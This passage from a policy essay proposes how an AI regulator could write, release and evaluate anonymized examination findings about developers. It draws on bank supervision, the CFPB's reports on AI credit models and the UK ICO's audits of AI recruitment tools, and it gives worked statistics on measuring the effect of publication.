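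The regulator's own files would also attract thieves, because they would describe unrepaired weaknesses at every leading developer. Bank regulators addressed a similar danger in July 2026 with a joint statement that lets examiners read the most sensitive material at the bank instead of copying it to government systems (Federal Reserve, *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information*, 2026). The regulators also promised to tell affected banks about a material breach within 72 hours of discovering it. But Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, points out that nobody can enforce this promise, whereas a binding rule gives banks 36 hours to report their own serious breaches. An AI regulator should go to the developer's premises to read anything that could help someone steal model weights, and the law should require the regulator to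 report its own breaches.

Customers and investors may want to know which developer was at fault. Customers have the strongest claim when they could protect themselves, for example by refusing to give an agent access to their files. The regulator can often meet this need by requiring the developer to notify customers directly. For investors, the regulator should not copy the bank rule that can stop a firm from disclosing what examiners found. A developer should be free to publish findings about itself, and an examination should not excuse it from any duty under securities law. But developers with clean results will publish them too, which will make the others easier to identify.

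A plaintiff's lawyer could also use an anonymized finding to decide which records to request from the developer being sued, even without knowing which developer the finding described. A statutory privilege should protect examiners' opinions and what employees told them, but leave the developer's own logs, test results and emails available to the court. If the privilege covered those records too, a company could keep evidence out of court by showing it to an examiner. Similarly, under the OCC's proposal, the OCC's copy of a bank's business plan would be confidential supervisory information, but the bank's own copy would not. The agency also specifies that disclosing a record would not waive its privilege. An AI regulator would need the same assurance before publishing summaries.

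### One finding in three versions

A regulator can reconcile some of these interests through layered release, writing different versions of a finding for different readers. Suppose examiners discover that a developer's monitoring software does not record commands an agent passes to a second program.

| Version | Readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Anyone | Monitoring missed some of what agents did; developers should check that their records are complete |
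| Developer version | Safety and security staff at companies that run similar agents | The kinds of program involved, a test that reveals the gap and the repair that worked |
| Government file | The regulator, and other agencies that need it | The company's name, the logs, the examiners' opinion of its managers and the deadline for repair |

The developer version is the most useful for making repairs and the hardest to protect, because dozens of people might read it and some of them will change employers. The OCC proposal offers a possible model. It would let banks give confidential findings to a trade association that combines them without names. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) lists the conditions, which include a confidentiality agreement and a written plan for a specific collection lasting no more than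 three months. Morrison Foerster adds that the OCC could enforce the confidentiality agreement in court and would have to be notified of violations.

An AI regulator could use similar agreements and require recipients to keep the text out of their models' training data. It could also vary the wording slightly for each company to help trace leaks. Leaks would still be possible, so the developer version should contain only what recipients need to find and fix the fault.

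Competition law is the other difficulty. Rivals that exchange information about their plans may end up coordinating prices or product releases, which is why the Frontier Model Forum's director asked Congress for clearer guidance. The FDIC has asked the public how to avoid antitrust problems if outside organizations pool banks' confidential information. The risk is smaller if the regulator sends the same text to every eligible company and leaves out prices, customers and release dates. The risk grows if the companies meet to discuss the finding, because a conversation about fixing a flaw could turn into an agreement to delay a product. Excluding small developers could give the large ones an advantage, so eligibility should depend on whether a company could have the flaw.

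The FDIC also asked whether readers could work out a bank's identity from pooled information, and what to do if an organization published an inaccurate summary of that information. The risk of inaccurate summaries is a good reason for an AI regulator to write the public version itself, because readers could not check an industry group's summary against confidential files.

### Whether anonymity shields firms that deserve exposure

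If findings are anonymous, a developer that cut corners might keep customers who would have left if they had known, while its more careful competitors shared the suspicion. The usual answer is that anonymity covers only supervision, and regulators can still name a firm through enforcement. According to the Volcker Alliance's *Federal Reserve Supervision and Disclosure of Enforcement Data*, the Federal Reserve makes its formal enforcement actions public but keeps its findings and informal actions confidential.

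The case of Silicon Valley Bank shows that this answer helps little when supervisors do not escalate. They spent seven months preparing an agreement with the bank, but it was an informal action, so the public would not have heard about it even if supervisors had delivered it in time.

Regulators can also change how readily they take enforcement action. On August 27, 2026, the OCC and FDIC finalized standards that direct examiners toward material financial risks, as Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes the change as an effort to limit supervisory warnings and enforcement actions. The agencies want examiners to spend less time on process and documentation, which may be sensible. But with fewer enforcement actions and warnings, regulators would name fewer firms and have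 fewer findings to publish anonymously.

Anonymity is therefore much easier to defend if the regulator does not have sole discretion over naming developers. A law could set a deadline for repairs, as audit regulation does for criticisms of quality control. If a developer missed it, the regulator would have to name the developer or justify its silence to an independent inspector. The law could also require the regulator to publish a developer's examination file after a serious accident, with dangerous details removed. The Federal Reserve chose to publish Silicon Valley Bank's file after the bank failed. Some developers might tell examiners less under these rules, but one that reported a fault and repaired it on time would have little to fear from the deadline.

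## Writing a finding, releasing it and checking its effect

A regulator that publishes findings about AI developers can borrow much of the CFPB's format. In January 2025 the agency devoted an issue of *Supervisory Highlights* to lenders that use AI and other complex models to decide who gets credit.

### The CFPB's findings on AI credit models

The CFPB paired its examiners with data scientists and other technologists for this work. The issue has three entries, each in roughly the same order: the practice examined, the fault, why it matters, the correction ordered and the firms' response. One entry covers car lenders, some of whose credit scoring models used more than a thousand input variables, many of which lenders do not traditionally consider.

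| Part of the finding | What the CFPB reported about the car lenders | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Practice examined | Credit scoring models, some with over a thousand inputs | How many lenders and models it examined, and when |
| Fault | No adequate review of inputs before use; poor records of why the lender needed them | Which kinds of input caused concern |
| Why it matters | An input, alone or combined with others, can stand in for race, sex or another protected trait | How large the differences between groups were |
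| Correction ordered | Review the inputs; look for less discriminatory models | The deadline, and how thorough a review would be enough |
| Response | Lenders proposed new policies, which examiners were still reviewing | Whether examiners accepted them |

The most useful detail is that the bad inputs got in because lenders kept any input that their analysis showed contributed to accuracy, without asking how much. Another lender could check for the same problem by listing the inputs that add almost nothing and seeing which of them predict an applicant's race.

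An entry on credit card lenders has the strongest evidence. Examiners found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white ones, then used open-source software to build alternatives to the lenders' models. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce the disparities "meaningfully" with "comparable" predictive performance. This is a good answer to a lender that believes a fairer model must be less accurate. But without figures, the lender can't tell whether examiners would accept a small loss of accuracy as comparable. Even a rough range would have helped readers, and there are so many card lenders that it wouldn't have identified any of them.

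The last entry is about the reasons lenders must give people they turn down. Car lenders had not checked that their methods for identifying those reasons from a complex model were accurate. Examiners told them to test the methods, and the lenders reported back on their testing.

The CFPB could easily have filled some of the gaps. In its October 2024 issue on car finance, it stated that examiners had generally completed their work between November 1, 2023 and August 30, 2024, but in the AI issue it referred only to "recent examinations." The FDIC publishes the number of examinations and grades violations by severity. Only 29 of the 1,155 violations it cited in 2025 received the top grade, which typically means that the bank owed customers more than $10,000 in total or had done something comparably serious, such as engaging in a pattern of discrimination. Busy readers can use a severity grade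 to decide what to check first, and it reveals very little about who was at fault.

The legal basis of the AI issue is also unclear. The CFPB described disparities, risks and deficient controls at the card lenders, but did not explicitly say that any of them had broken the law. Much of what examiners ordered relied on disparate impact, the idea that a lender can be liable for a policy that treats everyone alike but harms a protected group without a good business reason. In April 2026, the CFPB issued a rule that removed this test and declared that the underlying statute does not recognize such liability, according to *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency's web page on its fair lending regulation. The rule took effect on July 21, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Two nonprofit groups sued over it on October 29, according to their lawyers' press release, *Trump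 Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

A lender reading the issue in December 2026 would therefore need a lawyer to work out which parts still apply. The orders to search for less discriminatory models have lost much of their legal basis, at least for now, but the duty to give rejected applicants accurate reasons remains. If the CFPB had stated the legal basis of each order separately, readers could have worked this out themselves.

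### The UK's audits of AI recruitment tools

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, published a fuller anonymous account two months before the CFPB's. Between August 2023 and May 2024, it audited companies that make AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job candidates, with the companies' agreement. According to the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), auditors read policies, interviewed technical and privacy staff and reviewed design documents. They covered the same subjects at every company so that they could identify common themes.

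Each chapter of findings begins with the articles of the law that the auditors checked against. The ICO then describes common practice, makes separate recommendations to the toolmakers and to the employers who use the tools, and usually adds an example of good practice and a case study. It introduces optional ideas with the word "Consider," which helps readers tell suggestions from legal duties.

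The case studies are specific enough for other companies to use. One company, "Organisation A," told the public that it kept candidates' profiles for a year, but it restarted the year whenever it updated a profile, so it kept most of its database indefinitely. Another company's privacy policy referred candidates to the employers' policies for details, and those policies referred them back. Any company in the business could check for either fault in an hour or so.

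The ICO also reused its labels for different companies, a practice AI regulators could copy. In most of the case studies, Organisation A runs a database of candidates, but in the chapter on transparency, Organisation A scores written interview answers and Organisation B runs the database. Readers therefore can't learn about one company by following a letter through the report, as they could by following a color through AISI's 2024 model tests. But the ICO described the database business in nearly identical words each time, so a reader may still connect those case studies.

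Like the CFPB, the ICO was vague about numbers. In announcing the results, it said it had audited "several" companies (ICO, 2024), and its findings use words such as "most" and "a small number." It gave exact figures for its 296 recommendations, of which the companies accepted 97 percent in full and 3 percent in part. The ICO later followed up with some companies that had serious outstanding problems and confirmed that they had begun work on those problems.

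The 97 percent is encouraging, but it comes from companies that had volunteered for an audit, and agreeing to a recommendation is easier than carrying it out. It also doesn't cover companies that only read the report. The ICO's follow-up in March 2026, *Recruitment rewired*, drew on conversations with more than 30 employers. The earlier audits had covered toolmakers, so comparing the two sets of results can't show whether anyone improved. In the follow-up's *Key findings* chapter, the ICO calls the results a snapshot and notes that they describe no actual cases of harm.

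### The complaint about thin reasoning

The CFPB published its finding on missing car options in July 2023, and that October the American Financial Services Association, the trade group for consumer lenders, objected in detail. AFSA (2023) argued that the CFPB was wrong to see borrowers as victims, because the dealer had cheated only the finance company. It reasoned that buyers can see whether a truck has a bedliner, and that they agree on a price with the dealer before the dealer sends the false list of options to the finance company. The price therefore never included the missing options, and the borrower owed the right amount. AFSA added that the borrower might even have got a better loan because the car looked more valuable on paper.

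The disagreement is about whether the loan amount included money for options that the car did not have. The CFPB said that it did. AFSA replied that the agency had assumed this, and asked it to withdraw the finding unless it could supply more facts. *AFSA raises concerns about sufficiency of CFPB's Supervisory Highlights* (2023), written by lawyers for Consumer Finance Monitor, takes AFSA's side. The examiners may well have been right, since they had seen the contracts and AFSA was describing how such sales usually work, but the CFPB did not publish the evidence. A sentence such as "the contracts we reviewed listed the options and charged the borrower for them" would have answered most of the objection without identifying any lender.

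AFSA (2025) made similar complaints about the October 2024 issue on car finance. Examiners had found that servicers repossessed cars from borrowers who had already paid or arranged to pay. AFSA wanted to know how often this happened, because a servicer could avoid the mistake by refusing to negotiate once it has ordered a repossession, which would leave many borrowers worse off. It also asked whether "originator" meant the dealer or the finance company, since the two have different duties. These questions are reasonable because a reader trying in good faith to comply would need the answers, though lenders also have an interest in disputing findings that could cost them money.

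The letter is also modest evidence that firms use the series. AFSA, a trade group, wrote that companies rely on it to review and adjust their policies, even as it complained about the contents.

Thin reasoning is more troubling when a finding is new. Other industry lawyers, in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB's Summer Edition of Supervisory Highlights Focuses on Auto Lending* (2023), thought that most of that summer's findings concerned well-understood problems, but they called the one on car options "brand-new" and said it tried to impose an unprecedented duty. This was the old complaint that the CFPB was making rules through supervision. AI regulators would face this complaint much more often, because few binding rules cover how a developer should test or monitor a model, so nearly every finding would be new.

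Three additions to each finding would answer most of these complaints:

- **Its legal status.** The regulator should say whether the firm broke a law, departed from its own published commitment or fell short of recommended practice, and whether anyone is contesting the rule involved.
- **The number of firms examined.** The regulator can give this number and the dates but, with so few developers, should leave out how many had the fault.
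- **The basis for each conclusion.** Examiners might have read logs, interviewed staff or run a test themselves. Readers should know which, and what the evidence could not settle.

If a regulator wants a recommended practice to become an expectation, it should also consult on it. In 2026 the ICO published its findings on employers while it consulted on updated guidance, as SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026) reports. Firms could then dispute the proposed standard without waiting for an examiner to apply it to them.

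### An invented finding

The example below is invented. It applies the CFPB's order and the three additions to a flawed test of an AI model's abilities.

> **Capability tests that stop a model before it can finish**
>
> Between February and May, examiners reviewed how six developers test whether a new model can carry out cyberattacks. At one or more developers, the test software stopped any command that ran longer than a fixed time, gave no error message and recorded the task as failed. Some tasks were impossible to complete within that time. Staff had not noticed because they had never run a correct solution through the software. This fault makes a model look less capable than it is, so a developer could release the model with safeguards that are too weak. Examiners found no evidence that this had happened. They read the test logs and had a sample of failed tasks run again without the time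 limit. The model completed some of them, but the sample was too small to show what its full score should have been. Examiners recommended that each developer concerned run a known correct solution to every task before testing a model, and investigate any task on which the solution fails. No law requires this check, and this finding does not create a duty to make it. Every developer concerned has added the check and is retesting affected models, but examiners have not yet verified the new results. Examiners rated the finding as moderate in severity. Other developers can make the same check in about a day.

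The finding leaves out the model, its score, the time limit and the number of developers at fault, but keeps the cause, the check and the danger to safeguards. Examiners admit twice that they don't know something. These admissions make the finding slightly less impressive, but they prevent the kind of argument AFSA had with the CFPB, in which outsiders had to guess what examiners had established and what they had assumed.

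### From draft to re-examination

The regulator should first send the draft to each firm it describes and allow about ten working days for a reply. The firm can correct facts, mark trade secrets and point out details that would identify it, but it should not be able to block publication. METR used much the same arrangement for its public report on four developers. If the firm disputes a conclusion and does not persuade the regulator, the published finding can state the disagreement in a sentence. Each firm should see only the facts from its own examination, because otherwise it would learn from the review which other firms had the fault.

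Specialists who did not write the draft should then review it for security. They should ask whether an attacker could use the text and whether the firm has fixed the weakness. They should also read the draft alongside the regulator's earlier publications and recent news to find details that would together identify a firm. This review has to come after the firm's corrections, since a correction can add a dangerous or revealing detail.

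The regulator then sends a private notice on the same day to every developer that could have the fault. The notice should include the technical detail that the public version omits. Waiting thirty days before publication would give most developers time to check for the fault and make a simple repair before attackers can read about it. A longer wait would help developers whose repairs are slow, but it would also give the notice more time to leak and leave smaller companies that are not on the list uninformed for longer. If the danger is urgent, the regulator would skip the earlier steps and send the private notice immediately.

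The regulator should publish each finding with a number, a date and a permanent web address, and correct it openly if it turns out to be wrong. When the law changes, the regulator should mark old findings as out of date but keep them at the same address. The CFPB instead removed its back issues and now directs readers to an outside archive that can't be searched, as Senate Banking Committee members complained.

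On the day of publication, the regulator should also write to each developer and ask for an answer by a stated date, perhaps 60 days later. The letter should ask what the developer checked, how it checked, what it found and what it changed. A specific question, such as "On how many of your test tasks did a known correct solution fail?", is much harder to answer without doing the work than "Have you considered this finding?", because every company will say yes to the latter.

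A private letter can also reveal repairs that companies would never announce. The Belfer Center's study of AI evaluations could not count such repairs. Developers will probably answer more openly if the law protects them from penalties for faults they find and repair this way. This protection should not cover false answers or harm that has already happened.

Finally, examiners should go back and test some of the answers at every developer, including those that reported no fault, because a developer that missed the fault through a careless check would send the same letter as one without the fault. They should also return to the firm where they first found the fault. The CFPB's AI issue described lenders' proposals that examiners were still reviewing. Other lenders would have learned from a short update a year later which repairs examiners accepted.

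### Why counting developers proves little

There are so few developers that counting how many have the fault before and after publication may not show whether publication worked. Even if none had the fault afterward, the drop might be hard to distinguish from chance.

Suppose that five developers have a fault and a year later all five have fixed it. An exact sign test compares the number of developers that improved with the number that got worse. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the chance that all five would go in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. The test is two-sided, so the 2 covers both the case where all five improve and the case where all five get worse. Researchers conventionally look for a figure below 0.05, so five fixes out of five would not be statistically significant.

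With six developers, the figure is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.031, which passes. But if one of the six got worse instead of better, the figure would rise to about 0.22, which fails.

Passing the test would not show that publication had worked, either. The test assumes that without publication, faults would be as likely to appear as to disappear. But the regulator probably chose this fault because it was unusually common that year, so it would tend to become less common anyway. And if examiners found the fault at all six developers, they would have told all six to fix it, so the repairs would show that developers obey examiners, not that publication works. To learn the effect of publication, the regulator has to look at developers that had the fault and read about it but were not told by examiners to fix it. In a group of six, there may be two or three of those.

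### Counting faults and staggering their release

A regulator will find many more faults than there are developers. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations in one round of audits. Many must have overlapped, but an AI regulator could plausibly collect 40 distinct minor faults in a year.

Suppose examiners find 40 faults, each at one developer, and have not yet looked for them at the others. The regulator publishes 20 chosen by lot and holds back the other 20. A year later, examiners look for all 40 at the other developers and find 6 of the published faults and 14 of the unpublished ones. If publication made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 2.6 percent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two small groups.

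Even ten faults could be informative. Suppose the regulator published five and held back five, and examiners later found all of the unpublished ones elsewhere but none of the published ones. The probability of a split that uneven, in either direction, arising by chance would be 0.8 percent. With five developers, the lowest probability possible is 6.25 percent.

The comparison is also fairer than a count of developers. If all developers become more careful during the year, perhaps because of a new law or a frightening accident, faults in both groups should become rarer. Drawing lots prevents the regulator from publishing mainly the faults it expects to be widespread or easy to fix.

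The drawback is that the regulator waits a year to publish faults that other developers may have. It should never delay publishing a serious one. For minor faults, it can shorten the wait by publishing half in January and half in July. Most software teams keep a dated history of every change to their code, so examiners could visit once, at the end of the year, and see when each developer made each repair.

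These invented results are for 40 faults, each of which one other developer also had in January:

| Faults | Repaired January–June | Repaired July–December | Not repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 published in January | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| 20 published in July | 2 | 11 | 7 |

In the first half of the year, developers repaired 12 of the published faults and 2 of the unpublished ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 0.2 percent of the time. Repairs of the unpublished faults rose as soon as the regulator published them in July. A general improvement in safety would not explain this pattern, because it would have increased repairs in both groups at about the same time.

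### What could still mislead the regulator

Each fault counts as a separate trial in these percentages, but one new head of testing might repair ten faults in a month. If most of the ten happened to be in the January group, publication would look more effective than it was. The regulator should record each developer's results separately in its own files, and be wary of the difference between the groups if one company accounts for most of it.

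Publication could also look less effective than it was. A developer that reads about one broken test may check all its tests and repair several faults the regulator has not yet published. Engineers who change jobs take their knowledge with them, and developers may already be sharing some of it through the Frontier Model Forum. Each of these would make the two groups look more alike.

Developers also learn from a finding what examiners will look for. A company might run correct solutions through its test software, as the invented finding recommends, but ignore a similar fault that this check would miss. Examiners should therefore look for the underlying problem with a method the finding did not describe. They should search equally hard for unpublished faults, which may take discipline when they have just read about the published ones.

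AI developers replace their software so often that some faults will disappear without being deliberately repaired. This should affect both groups about equally in the first six months, but a simple count of faults that disappeared would overstate the number of deliberate repairs.

The effect of publication is the hardest to isolate. Under the sequence above, a developer gets a private notice, then a public finding, then a letter with a deadline, and knows that examiners will return. Any of these could prompt a repair. For some randomly chosen minor faults, the regulator could send the private notice and the letter but delay the public version by six months. If developers repaired those faults as often as other minor faults, publication would be adding little for the companies on the regulator's list, though it might still help smaller companies that never received the notice.
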